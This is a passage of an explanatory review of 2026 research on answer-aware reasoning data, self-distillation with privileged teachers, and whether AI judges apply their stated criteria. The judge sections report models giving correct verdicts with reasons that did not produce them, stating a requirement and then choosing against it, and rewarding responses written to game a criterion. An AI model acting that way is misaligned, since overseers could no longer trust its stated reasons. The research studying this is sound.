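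Lee and colleagues attributed much of the damage to reasoning that states the answer early. Nearly half of the reasoning written toward an answer stated it within the first fifth, compared with 27 percent of the answer-blind reasoning. A model trained only on the reasoning that stated the answer early scored 64.2 on MATH-500. A model trained on answer-blind reasoning for the same problems scored 94.0, so the choice of problems does not explain the low score.

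They then deleted only the line in which each piece of reasoning first stated the answer, about 1.4 percent of the text, and trained again. The score rose from 64.2 to 88.8, so most of the remaining reasoning was evidently good enough to learn from. A plausible explanation is that a writer who knows the answer can state it at once, while a model that imitates this has to guess, and then correct the guess in the rest of its reasoning if it is wrong.

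The trained model's output fits this explanation. It stated its final answer early in 49 percent of cases, compared with 37 percent for the model trained on answer-blind reasoning. It also wrote about 29 percent more text and failed to finish 7.4 percent of the problems, compared with 0.4 percent. On problems that both models solved, the difference in early answers was still about 10 percentage points, but it shrank to between 2 and 4 points when the researchers defined "early" by a fixed number of characters instead of a fraction of the text.

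An early answer does not prove post-hoc rationalization, because the model might state a guess, check it and then revise it. Only altering the later reasoning would show whether it affects the final answer.

These experiments used only problems the writer could solve unaided, but STaR gives hints on problems it can't solve. Lee and colleagues tested this too, by adding reasoning written with hints to a set of correct answer-blind reasoning. The additional data lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 95.2 to 91.2. Another model scored 79.6 before training, 92.2 after training without the additional data, and 90.7 after training with it. Adding hinted reasoning helped GPT-J in 2022, but it slightly harmed these much stronger models, even though it gave them more problems to learn from.

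The effect also appears in programming, where models trained on reasoning written toward a reference solution had a test pass rate about 9 points lower. These results all come from models that imitate finished reasoning, not models that write their own and get guidance from a teacher that sees the answer.

### When a visible answer helps

In some tasks, the input contains all the facts needed for the reasoning, and the model has to connect them. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, trained Qwen3-8B on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. The input includes those passages along with irrelevant ones. In the table, only MuSiQue resembles the training data.

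| Training data | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 34.2 | 51.6 | 50.3 | 62.3 |
| Answers alone | 56.2 | 47.9 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| The model's own correct reasoning | 42.6 | 52.1 | 51.2 | 62.7 |
| STaR, including hints | 51.0 | 61.3 | 58.3 | 58.7 |
| ReDiST | 58.4 | 68.6 | 63.3 | 64.0 |

Training with STaR beat training on the model's own correct reasoning by 7 to 9 points on three of the four tests, but scored 4 points lower on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. As in 2022, hints let the model learn from questions it had failed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the answer.

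ReDiST, the researchers' own method, starts with the model's attempts. Another model improves the reasoning in correct attempts by checking it against the passages. For wrong attempts, that model also receives the correct answer and repairs the reasoning so that the passages support it. A frozen copy of the original model then reads each version, and the researchers keep the one that makes the correct answer most probable, provided the copy gives that answer. ReDiST also puts extra weight on the final answer during training, so the repairs account for only part of its success.

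Seeing the answer probably does less harm here because it helps the writer find the relevant passages, and the reasoning then shows how they fit together. A model trained on that reasoning can learn to make such connections when it doesn't have the answer. In competition mathematics, the hard part is often finding an approach, and a writer justifying a known answer can leave out that search.

ReDiST's selection step favors reasoning that makes the answer easy to predict, which Peng and colleagues count as probabilistic anchoring. Reasoning can score highly on this measure by establishing the answer or by simply stating it. The experiment with the deleted line suggests that this difference greatly affects a model trained on the text.

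## Does a teacher that sees the answer teach better reasoning?

In on-policy self-distillation, a model learns from reasoning it wrote itself (hence "on-policy") instead of imitating reasoning written toward a known answer. The model being trained, called the student, writes an attempt without seeing the answer. A copy of the model, called the teacher, can see the answer and scores the attempt word by word.

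Zhao and colleagues introduced the method for mathematics in 2026. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, describe its steps:

1. The student receives a problem and writes an attempt of up to 1,024 tokens.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the student, receives the problem, a worked solution and the attempt. It writes nothing. At each position in the attempt, it computes a probability for every possible next token.
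3. At each position, the loss measures the gap between the teacher's probabilities, p_T, and the student's, p_S, by summing over every token v in the vocabulary: Σᵥ p_T(v) log [p_T(v) / p_S(v)]. This is the forward KL divergence, which is zero when the two agree.
4. Training adjusts the student to reduce the average gap. The student's probability rises for tokens that the teacher considers more likely than the student does, and falls for the others.

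If the student makes a sign error, the teacher, which can see the solution, might give "wait" a high probability as the next token, and the student would learn to stop and check. A finished solution contains no such error, so a model trained only on finished solutions gets no practice at recovering from one. The student's attempt is forward-generated, and only the teacher's scores depend on the answer. Reinforcement learning also trains on the student's attempts, but it usually gives one reward for the whole attempt instead of a signal at every token.

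### What the student can't copy

Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove a limit on what the student can learn this way. Let z be the problem and the attempt so far, R the information that only the teacher has, and q(· | z, R) the teacher's next-token probabilities. The student has only z, so the probabilities that minimize its expected loss are

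p\*(· | z) = E[q(· | z, R)]

This is the teacher's prediction averaged over everything R might be, given z.

Suppose the student has narrowed the answer down to 12 or 18 and both are equally likely. A teacher that sees 12 gives "12" a probability of 90 percent and "18" 10 percent, and a teacher that sees 18 does the reverse. The student does best by giving each 50 percent. Its uncertainty is then 1 bit, compared with about 0.47 bits for the teacher, and the difference of 0.53 bits is a loss that training cannot remove.

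However, averaging preserves anything the teacher would do whichever answer it sees. If the teacher would skip a final check either way, the averaged teacher skips it too. The student can therefore fully learn the teacher's confidence without learning which answer is right.

The proof covers the plain forward KL loss, but many experiments cap parts of that loss. The limit also applies only to information that the student can't recover from what it has, and a math problem normally has one correct answer, which a capable enough student could work out.

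### A better solver but not a better teacher

Extra information helps the teacher solve problems. Hossain and colleagues cut off failed attempts by Qwen3 models at various points and had the same models continue them. The table shows how often the continuations reached the correct answer.

| Extra information | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None (the student) | 37% | 50% |
| Full solution | 77% | 67% |
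| Answer only | 61% | 59% |
| Unrelated solution | 32% | 37% |

When the original attempt had succeeded, the student finished correctly on its own at least 95 percent of the time, so seeing the solution could help only a little. The teacher's advantage is therefore greatest on failed attempts, where it depends most on information the student lacks.

In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model served as the teacher. With eight tries at each of 725 competition problems, it solved 76.4 percent from the questions alone, 95.9 percent when given full solutions and 99.4 percent when given plans. But students scored 56 percent on AIME 2025 whether their teacher had been given solutions or plans, below the baseline of 66 percent.

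Some of these students referred to "the given solution" during the test, although they had received only the question. Du and colleagues don't report how often this happened. In a separate experiment, they gave the teacher an outline of the solution and let it continue the student's attempt from points where the two strongly disagreed. Within 16 tokens, 507 continuations mentioned the outline and only 64 contained a recognizable correction.

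A teacher can also reach the right answer without finding the student's mistake. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) gave Qwen3 teachers partial attempts that contained a verified error. The teachers completed 74.5 to 88.5 percent of them correctly with the solution, compared with 48.5 to 66 percent without it. But when asked whether a partial attempt was correct so far, they flagged only 13 to 25.5 percent of the faulty ones. They may simply have used the solution to solve the problem again.

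### Losses in reasoning models

In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) report the largest losses that Robert and Qader collected for reasoning models, up to 17 percent of the original score. With teachers that saw full solutions, they trained five models that write long reasoning before answering. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of 30 competition problems.

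| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0 | 68.3 |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2 | 60.4 |

The losses appeared when the models were allowed to give long answers. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did about as well as the original models or better. With a limit of 32,000 or more, their responses were much shorter than the original models' and their accuracy was the same or lower.

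Training on short attempts can't fully explain the loss of accuracy. Under the same training limit, a Qwen3-8B teacher without the solution raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 37.2 to 39.2 percent, but with the solution it lowered the score to 35.0 percent. The student's use of "wait" fell from 3.85 to 2.54 times per 1,000 tokens when the teacher had the solution, and hardly changed when it didn't. The teacher with the solution lowered the probability of "but" and "maybe" even in an attempt that later reached the correct answer. Kaur and colleagues caution that these patterns don't prove that using fewer such words caused the loss of accuracy.

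A model's average accuracy can also rise while its answers become less varied. Robert and Qader cite work by Nicolicioiu and colleagues in which self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single try from 71.9 to 73.4 percent, but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 16 tries from 83.6 to 78.5 percent.

### Learning by moving away from the teacher

*Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (He, Li et al., 2026) argues that a teacher that sees the solution mainly changes how much the student reasons. When Qwen3-1.7B was trained with the plain loss, it moved closer to its teacher, but its responses shrank from about 3,900 to 2,500 tokens and its AIME 2024 score fell from 14.8 to 9.4 percent.

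The results reversed with the original method's cap on each token's contribution to the gap. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 26.3 to 49.6 percent and its responses more than doubled in length, while its predictions moved further from the teacher's.

A two-token example shows how a cap can have this effect. Suppose the student gives "wait" and "so" 50 percent each, while the teacher gives "wait" 20 percent and "so" 80 percent. In the sum, "so" contributes 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.38, and "wait" contributes 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about −0.18. A cap of 0.05 reduces the contribution of "so" to 0.05 and keeps it there when its probability changes slightly. The student can then lower its loss only by making "wait" more likely, which moves it away from the teacher.

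He and colleagues next trained students to move away from the teacher. If p is the student's probability for a token and q the teacher's, the new target is proportional to p²/q, or to a milder version. At its best, this raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 27.1 to 73.8 percent. When pushed too far, it made every response hit the 32,000-token limit, and accuracy fell to zero.

Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they reason at length in writing before answering, and He and colleagues kept it off throughout. With thinking mode on, the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 75.8 percent on the same test in Kaur and colleagues' experiments. The 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models also stayed below their thinking-mode scores. Moving away from the teacher may therefore have mostly restored reasoning the models could already do.

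Qwen3-8B still reached 71.5 percent when the teacher's prompt contained solutions to other problems. When a relevant and an irrelevant solution both noticeably changed a token's probability, they changed it in the same direction more than 91 percent of the time. Averaging over possible solutions would remove what is specific to each solution but preserve a shared effect like this.

### Gains, with and without the right solution

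*Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) also reports that showing the teacher solutions to other problems could help. With thinking mode off, Qwen3-8B scored 28.5 percent on AIME 2024 before training. It scored 45.0 percent after training with the correct solutions in the teacher's prompt, and 55.8 percent after training with solutions to different problems there instead. For Qwen3-4B, showing the teacher the same algebra example for every problem also worked, even when the example contained an error.

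Some texts lowered Qwen3-4B's score, however. It was 23.2 percent before training, 18.7 percent after training with solved physics problems, and 5.2 percent when the example was 1 + 1. A worked math solution thus seems to make the teacher more useful, though the physics examples differed from the math ones in more than their subject.

*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of information across five models. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in points, for two limits on the length of training attempts.

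| Teacher's information | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | +0.9 | −1.0 |
| Unrelated solution | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Answer only | −3.7 | −5.0 |

The answer shown to the teacher didn't have to be correct either. On a subset of problems with whole-number answers, Qwen3-1.7B's score rose from 34.0 to 39.9 percent when the teacher saw correct answers, and to 40.8 or 42.2 percent when it saw wrong ones. The student's improvement evidently didn't come from the teacher passing on the right answers.

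*What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) reports that showing the teacher a less specific hint, such as the name of a strategy or the type of problem, can give better results than showing it a full solution. The best hints beat full solutions by 1.4 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.6 points for an 8-billion-parameter one. Answers alone scored within 0.2 points of full solutions. The best information to show varied with the model and the task.

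Hossain and colleagues got steadier gains by choosing which attempts to train on. Their method, OASIS, samples eight attempts per problem and trains on the shortest one with a correct answer. The teacher also sees another attempt at the same problem, usually one that failed. OASIS raised average accuracy by 3.2 to 3.8 points across three model sizes and needed no written solutions. The teacher's predictions on successful attempts hardly depend on the extra attempt it sees, so the student can copy them more closely without seeing it.

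The best evidence that solutions themselves can help comes from Qiu and Agarwal's test of Purified OPSD. This variant discounts the part of the teacher's signal that is due to the solution alone. With thinking mode on for both teacher and student, it ended 0.7 to 1.9 points above the starting models, while the standard method ended 1.9 to 3.6 points below them. Without the solution, the teacher would have been identical to the student at the start and taught it nothing, so the gain must have depended on the solution in some way.

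### Why the results conflict

Thinking mode explains much of the disagreement. Li and colleagues varied it separately for the student's training attempts and the teacher, which always saw the full solution. These are averages over three Qwen3 models:

| Student's training attempts | Teacher | Mode in the test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Thinking | Thinking | 53.5 | 50.7 |
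| Thinking | Not thinking | Thinking | 53.5 | 36.6 |
| Not thinking | Thinking | Thinking | 53.5 | 56.2 |
| Not thinking | Thinking | Not thinking | 15.8 | 19.6 |
| Not thinking | Not thinking | Not thinking | 15.8 | 15.2 |

Accuracy rose only when a thinking teacher scored attempts written without thinking. In the third row, accuracy was still 55.4 percent without the solution in the teacher's prompt, so most of the gain came from the teacher thinking when the student did not. Qiu and Agarwal likewise found that thinking teachers without the solution produced better non-thinking students than teachers with it, by 15.2 points for Qwen3-4B and 8.6 for Qwen3-8B.

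Whether the student thinks during training also helps explain why Kaur and colleagues found losses where Zhao and colleagues found gains. According to Ichihara and colleagues, the original setup for Qwen3-1.7B paired a non-thinking student with a thinking teacher, whereas Kaur and colleagues' main experiments trained on attempts generated with thinking on. When Kaur and colleagues turned thinking off during training, Qwen3-4B stayed at 59.0 percent instead of falling to 53.2 percent.

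But thinking mode can't explain Ichihara and colleagues' gains with Qwen3-4B and 8B, since neither the teacher nor the student used it. Their loss was capped, so their students may have improved by moving away from the teacher, as in He and colleagues' experiments. Hossain and colleagues found that a cap of 0.05 removed 94 to 97 percent of the positive part of the gap. Qiu and Agarwal saw accuracy decline late in training even without a cap, so the cap isn't the only cause of trouble.

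The effect of model size is less clear. In Hossain and colleagues' main comparison, the gain from the standard method shrank from 3.05 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 1.98 and 0.14 for the two larger ones. Larger models can solve more problems without the solution, so it helps them less. But in a second comparison, with more training, the two larger models scored about 3.7 and 2.2 points higher with the standard method than the original models did, so the near-zero gain for the largest model depended partly on the amount of training.

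The studies disagree most about showing the teacher only the answer. This did less damage than showing it a full solution in Kaur and colleagues' experiments, more in Li and colleagues', and about the same in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*. Results from He and colleagues suggest a possible reason. Moving the student away from the teacher lengthened responses when the answer in the teacher's prompt matched the student's own, and cut them to about three tokens when it didn't. The overall effect could therefore depend on how often the student is right, which varies with the model and the problems.

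Some of the smaller differences may be noise. Many of these tests have only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and many results come from a single training run. Most of the models also belong to the Qwen family, and Robert and Qader point out that even random training signals can raise Qwen models' scores. Qiu and Agarwal recommend comparing runs that differ only in whether the teacher sees the solution, and testing the students with thinking mode both on and off.

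## Do AI judges apply the criteria and reasons they state?

Developers often train a judge on pairs of responses already labeled with a winner. The judge reads the prompt and both responses, then writes several explanations that each end in a verdict. Training favors the explanations whose verdict matches the label. As in the other pipelines, the label exists before the explanations, but the judge does not see it while writing them, so the label can only affect which explanations training favors.

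In the simplest version, developers keep the explanations that reach the right verdict and fine-tune the judge on those, as OpenRubrics does. The more common version uses reinforcement learning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, describe how it works. An explanation earns a reward R of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The method subtracts the average reward R̄ for all the explanations of the same pair and divides by their standard deviation σ:

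A = (R − R̄) / σ

Training then makes every token of the explanation more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

Suppose a judge writes eight explanations about the two replies on autumn leaves and correctly picks the long reply in six of them. The average reward is 0.75 and σ is about 0.43, so A is 0.58 for each of the six and −1.73 for the other two. The judge might write in one of the six that only the long reply explains why maples turn red, and in another only that the long reply is "comprehensive." Every token in both explanations gets 0.58, including tokens that had no effect on the verdict.

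### Right verdicts with the main reasons missing

Wang and colleagues found that right answers with faulty reasoning were very rare on competition math problems. A judge choosing between two responses, however, can guess right half the time. To check judges' reasoning, the team used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explained their preferences in writing, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each judge's critique with the human one.

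Many right verdicts came with flawed critiques. The share was 26.1 percent when Gemini 2.5 Pro was itself the judge, 33.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44.2 percent for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, a model trained specifically to judge. A critique counted as flawed if it didn't match the human one closely enough, so a flawed critique could still have been true.

The comparison seems fairly reliable, though the researchers checked it on only 49 critiques they had labeled by hand. Gemini's assessments of the judge's critiques matched their labels 92 percent of the time when it was given the human critique, and 73 percent without it. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 73 and 27 percent. A weak model is therefore a poor check on a judge's reasons unless it has a good human critique to compare them with.

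Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, turned this kind of comparison into a score called rationale consistency. They also started from HelpSteer3:

1. GPT-5 splits an expert's written reasons into separate points and drops the vague ones. The researchers keep examples with three to seven points.
2. The judge lists a fixed number of reasons, such as five, and then gives its verdict.
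3. Another model scores how well each of the judge's reasons matches each human point, from 0 to 1. It then pairs them off, using each reason and each point at most once, so that the total is as high as possible.
4. Dividing this total by the number of human points gives the score for the example. Rationale consistency is the average over all examples.

In one example, a user wants ads for a game called Tips that mention playing in advance, with a "count limit" of 100. The expert preferred the second set of ads and made four points. The first set left out the game's name, used hashtags and went over 100 characters, while the second set failed to mention playing in advance. OpenAI's o3-mini also picked the second set, but it cited the emoji and the heading "Under 100 Characters" and matched none of the expert's points. The larger o3 matched all of them except the hashtags.

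The best of 19 models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency. o3-mini scored almost 50 percent lower than o3, although the two were similarly accurate. Gemini 3 Flash also scored well below Gemini 3 Pro at similar accuracy. The choice of matching model made little difference.

A score of 0.4 looks worse than it is, because a judge that lists five reasons can match at most five of seven human points, or 0.71, and two careful people may prefer the same response for different reasons. The differences between models' scores are more informative than how far each score falls below 1.

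Wang and colleagues use "deceptive alignment" to describe right verdicts given for the wrong reasons. The term usually refers to a model that behaves well during training to conceal different aims, and these results contain no evidence of concealment. If o3-mini chose the second set of ads because of the emoji and the heading, it gave poor reasons but reported them accurately.

### Training on the verdict alone

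The same researchers trained Qwen3 models as judges in two ways. They rewarded one version only for the right verdict. For the other, they multiplied that reward by a score for the model's reasons, so a right verdict with no human-like reasons received no reward.

The score for reasons also depends on their order, so a judge does better by putting its most important reasons first. At each position where the judge's reason matches a human point, the method computes the share of reasons so far that match. It then adds these shares and divides by the number of human points. With four human points and matches in first and third place, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.42. If the matches come second and third instead, it is (1/2 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.29.

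| Training | Rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 | Rationale consistency on creative writing | Reasons that praise one response without comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.239 | 17.8% |
| Right verdict rewarded | 0.211 | 0.168 | 62.0% |
| Verdict and reasons rewarded | 0.372 | 0.253 | 0.05% |

Verdict-only training lowered rationale consistency by 4 points on HelpSteer3 and by 7 on creative writing, which was not in the training data. The last column changed far more, and after verdict-only training most of the judge's reasons praised one response without mentioning the other. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge often picks the winner first and then praises it. That fits the pattern, but a judge that had compared the responses carefully could give the same reasons, because verdict-only training doesn't reward reporting the comparison.

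Both versions learned to match the training verdicts about equally well, but the one with rewarded reasons did better on new tests. On JudgeBench, which has difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, math and code, the larger model scored 82.0 percent with rewarded reasons and 75.7 without. The researchers also used each judge as a reward model to train another model, which scored 69.1 percent on creative writing with the judge whose reasons had been rewarded and 62.0 with the other. However, on a creative-writing test of how well the judges' reasons matched human ones, rewarding reasons raised the score only from 0.239 to 0.253. Most of the improvement in matching human reasons was on data similar to the training data.

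Wang and colleagues, who counted the flawed critiques, got similar results by adding a bonus when a correct verdict came with a critique close to the human one. A second model learned to predict this bonus for the many training pairs without human critiques. The bonus raised a 7-billion-parameter judge's average over seven test sets from 61.6 to 63.4 percent. The paper gives the second average as 64.8, which doesn't match its results for the individual sets. The judge's critiques of one test set also contained 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 after verdict-only training, when it used stock words such as "comprehensive" and "clear" more often.

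### Good reasons that don't produce the verdict

A judge's reasons may match a human expert's without having caused its verdict. For example, the judge could pick the longer reply by default, then look for the faults an expert would mention in the shorter one. Rewarding the verdict and the reasons together wouldn't discourage this, because the reward is high whenever both are right, whether or not the reasons led to the verdict.

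In one training run, Wang and colleagues rewarded the model's reasons and ignored its verdict, and the model gave verdicts that were inconsistent with its own reasoning. It had learned to list the points an expert would make without basing its verdict on them. Adding the verdict back to the reward made the two agree again, but this agreement doesn't show that the verdict came from the reasons, because the model could have fitted the reasons to the verdict.

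Counterfactual pairs can show what a verdict depends on. Bagaria and colleagues first tested how much of a verdict they could predict from the criterion alone. They then ran one experiment that changed the response and another that changed the criterion.

### Predicting the verdict from the criterion

Bagaria and colleagues mainly used HealthBench, a dataset of 5,000 health conversations with criteria that clinicians wrote for each one. Four models responded to the conversations, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, judged whether each response met each criterion. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the text of the criterion, much like the partial-input tests in language inference.

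Because most verdicts were the same, always guessing the more common one would have been right 76 to 89 percent of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on "met" and "not met" cases, so always guessing the same verdict scores 50 percent. The classifier scored 80 to 88 percent, depending on which model had written the answers. Criteria judged "not met" tended to be longer and more often contained words such as "not" and "fails."

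The judge may still have considered the answers, since some criteria are harder to meet than others. For example, most answers will fail a criterion that asks for a particular drug class and the correct starting dose, and a classifier can learn this even if the judge applies the criterion correctly. Bagaria and colleagues ran the other two experiments to separate the difficulty of a criterion from the judge's failure to use it.

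### Changing the response

In the first of these experiments, Mistral-7B, another small model, wrote two answers to the same conversation, one meant to meet a given criterion and one meant to violate it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then judged each answer separately. The table compares its verdicts on 493 pairs with the results expected from flipping a coin for each answer.

| Verdicts | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Coin flips |
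|---|---|---|
| Only the good answer meets the criterion (as expected) | 37.7% | 25% |
| Only the bad answer meets it | 17.8% | 25% |
| Both meet it | 21.7% | 25% |
| Neither meets it | 22.7% | 25% |

The judge did only slightly better than chance. Bagaria and colleagues checked the answers by hand but acknowledge that ambiguous criteria or badly constructed answers may still explain some of the failures. The pairs in which only the bad answer passed are the hardest to explain by a fixed habit, since a judge that always gave the same verdict would pass both answers or neither. These pairs suggest either mislabeled answers or a judge that couldn't tell whether these criteria were met.

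### Changing the criterion

The second experiment kept the conversation and answer the same but had Mistral-7B write a criterion with the opposite meaning, which should reverse the verdict. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reversed its verdict in only 16.8 percent of 1,000 cases when Gemma had written the answer and 32.2 percent when Llama had.

In nearly all the failures, the judge said "not met" under both the original criterion and the reversed one. This happened in 82.4 percent of the Gemma cases and 64.7 percent of the Llama cases, while the judge said "met" under both in only 0.8 and 3.1 percent. The judge may say "not met" to almost everything, but some of these verdicts could also be correct. If the original criterion asks for the right starting dose and the reversed one asks for a wrong dose, an answer that mentions no dose fails both. The researchers checked by hand that the meaning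 was reversed, but an answer can still fail two criteria with opposite meanings.

The experiment that changed the response doesn't have this problem, so its 37.7 percent is better evidence that the judge is weak. We can't infer much about stronger models from either result.

### Changing only the numbers

*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on the opposite requirement, that a verdict should stay the same when the meaning does. The audit kept the criterion but reversed the numbering of the five-point scale, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent." A judge that follows the descriptions should give an excellent summary a 5 on the original scale and a 1 on the reversed one. A score s on the reversed scale converts back to 6 − s.

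Even with sampling randomness turned off, judges don't always repeat their scores. Kim and colleagues therefore ran the ordinary scale twice and measured how often the two scores were identical, then subtracted how often scores stayed identical when the scale was reversed. The table shows results for four of the seven judges on SummEval, a set of news summaries.

| Judge | Same score when repeated | Same score when reversed | Difference in points |
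|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 25 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 77.9% | 3 |

Gemma is much more sensitive to the numbering than GPT-5.4, because its results barely change when the run is repeated with the same numbering. Without the repeated run, the two models would look about equally robust. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, 34 of the 35 combinations showed a positive difference, and 30 exceeded 2 points, which the researchers treat as large enough to matter.

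Many of these changes may be minor, since a move from 4 to 5 counts as a disagreement just as much as a move from 1 to 5. On SummEval, the systems that wrote the summaries still ranked in a similar order on both scales. For six of the seven judges, the numbering made the least difference for factual consistency, which can be checked against the source, and the most for coherence or relevance. That suggests judges rely more on habits about numbers when a criterion gives them little to check, although the pattern didn't hold for every type of task.

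Averaging scores from the ordinary and reversed scales matched human ratings better than a single run did in 13 of 14 comparisons. Much of this improvement probably came from averaging two runs of any kind. In 20 comparisons with averaging two runs on the same scale, using both scales never clearly beat both the ordinary pair and the reversed pair.

### Does the rubric add anything?

*PReMISE* proposes testing a rubric's usefulness by comparing how accurately a judge predicts human preferences with and without it. The method first has a model list criteria on which the two responses in a pair differ, then merges similar criteria until about 20 remain. With these initial rubrics, three judges averaged 65.0 percent accuracy across four datasets.

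On some criteria, the two responses got different scores, but the better one didn't tend to score higher. For example, most pairs may differ in length while the longer response wins only half the time. Keeping only the criteria on which the preferred response usually scored higher raised the average to 68.6 percent. But Qwen3-32B, the smallest of the three judges, still did worse with these rubrics than with no rubric.

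The judges' accuracy also varied little between rubrics. It was 68.2 percent with AgentEval, a method that writes criteria from a description of the task without using preference labels, and 82 percent of those criteria applied to a typical prompt. The judges were about as accurate with the Auto-Rubric criteria, which seldom applied. If the judges had decided mainly by applying the criteria, their accuracy should have differed more between such different rubrics. The AgentEval result also suggests that showing preference data to the rubric writer did little to improve these judges' accuracy.

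The same work tested whether judges apply the purpose of a criterion or only its wording. An attacking model wrote responses meant to score well on a criterion while violating its intent. For 46.4 percent of these responses, DeepSeek-V3 gave a high score and a third model confirmed the violation. Adding limits to the criteria, such as a clause about what not to reward, lowered this to 36.0 percent. The true rates may differ somewhat, since people agreed with only 72.7 percent of the third model's confirmations.

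### What judges do with better criteria

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that capable judges can follow a rubric. It contains 1,147 difficult pairs of responses, including many in which the losing response was longer, better formatted or more confident. For each prompt, two annotators independently wrote lists of yes-or-no requirements, and a senior reviewer merged the lists. The annotators didn't see the responses while writing, so they couldn't tailor a criterion to the winner or borrow its phrases.

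Each judge then saw the same pairs without a rubric, with a rubric that a model had written from the prompt, and with the human rubric:

| Judge | No rubric | Generated rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

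Most judges were about 27 points more accurate with human rubrics than with generated ones, and Gemini 3 Pro was 22 points more accurate. Since the judge and the responses stayed the same, the difference must come from the rubrics. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 61.2 percent of the pairs wrong without a rubric. The human rubric raised its accuracy by 46.1 points, so it must have corrected at least three quarters of its original errors. It couldn't have corrected them if it had ignored the criteria and followed its default preference.

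The generated rubrics failed mainly because they contained the wrong criteria. In one example, a user wants Java code that converts every possible SQL database query into the format of another database, MongoDB. The human rubric requires the response to admit that handling every case is unrealistic. The generated one instead requires specific software libraries that the user never mentioned. A judge reached the wrong verdict because it followed this criterion. It rejected the honest response and accepted one that falsely claimed to handle every case.

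People also did badly with generated rubrics. On a sample of 100 pairs, human evaluators were 92 percent accurate with human-written rubrics and 61 percent accurate with Gemini's. Gemini scored 83 and 54 percent, respectively. Sampling up to 32 generated rubrics left accuracy about the same, but increasing the number of human criteria from two to eight raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 75.4 to 85.3 percent.

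This comparison doesn't show whether backward-written criteria are worse than forward-written ones, because both kinds of rubric came from the prompt alone. It is also an easier test than reversing a criterion, because the human rubrics usually support the better response. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a judge would switch to the other response if the criterion favored it.

Even with human rubrics, judges sometimes stated a reason and then decided against it. One rubric required complete replacement code that the user could paste in. The judge wrote that response B failed this requirement, then chose B for its better diagnosis. In another case, both responses met every criterion, and the judge broke the tie with a standard of its own. Anyone who reads these explanations can at least see the problem, whereas a judge that had learned to make its reasons fit its verdict would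 have left out the failed requirement.

### Which of these judges learned from backward-written data?

Most of the judges in these experiments are general-purpose models that the researchers prompted without further training. They include the 19 models in the comparison of reasons, the judge in the HealthBench experiments, all seven in the scale audit, those that *PReMISE* tested, and the judges in the RubricBench comparison of rubrics. Some of the generated rubrics in that comparison came from a method labeled OpenRubric, but Zhang and colleagues ran it by prompting general models, not by using the trained OpenRubrics judge. Developers rarely publish their full training data, so some of these models may have seen backward-written text, but nobody trained them for these experiments on criteria written to fit a label.

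RM-R1 and the judges trained by the two groups led by Wang wrote their own reasons without seeing the label. Training then selected the reasons that led to the verdicts people or other labelers had already given. None of these judges learned from criteria that another model had written to explain a known winner.

The experiments changed the criterion only for judges without this kind of training, and measured trained judges' reasons under an unchanged criterion. A direct test would give a judge trained on data like that of OpenRubrics the same two responses, with a new criterion that favors the one that lost before.

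## How can training data make the verdict depend on the criterion?

A judge can score well on ordinary backward-written data without using the criterion, because each pair of responses comes with only one criterion and one label. Developers can change what the judge writes before its verdict by having it write an outline before its reasoning, or by rewarding reasons that match human ones. They can also change the examples so that a judge that ignores the criterion gets more of them wrong.

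### Writing the criterion first

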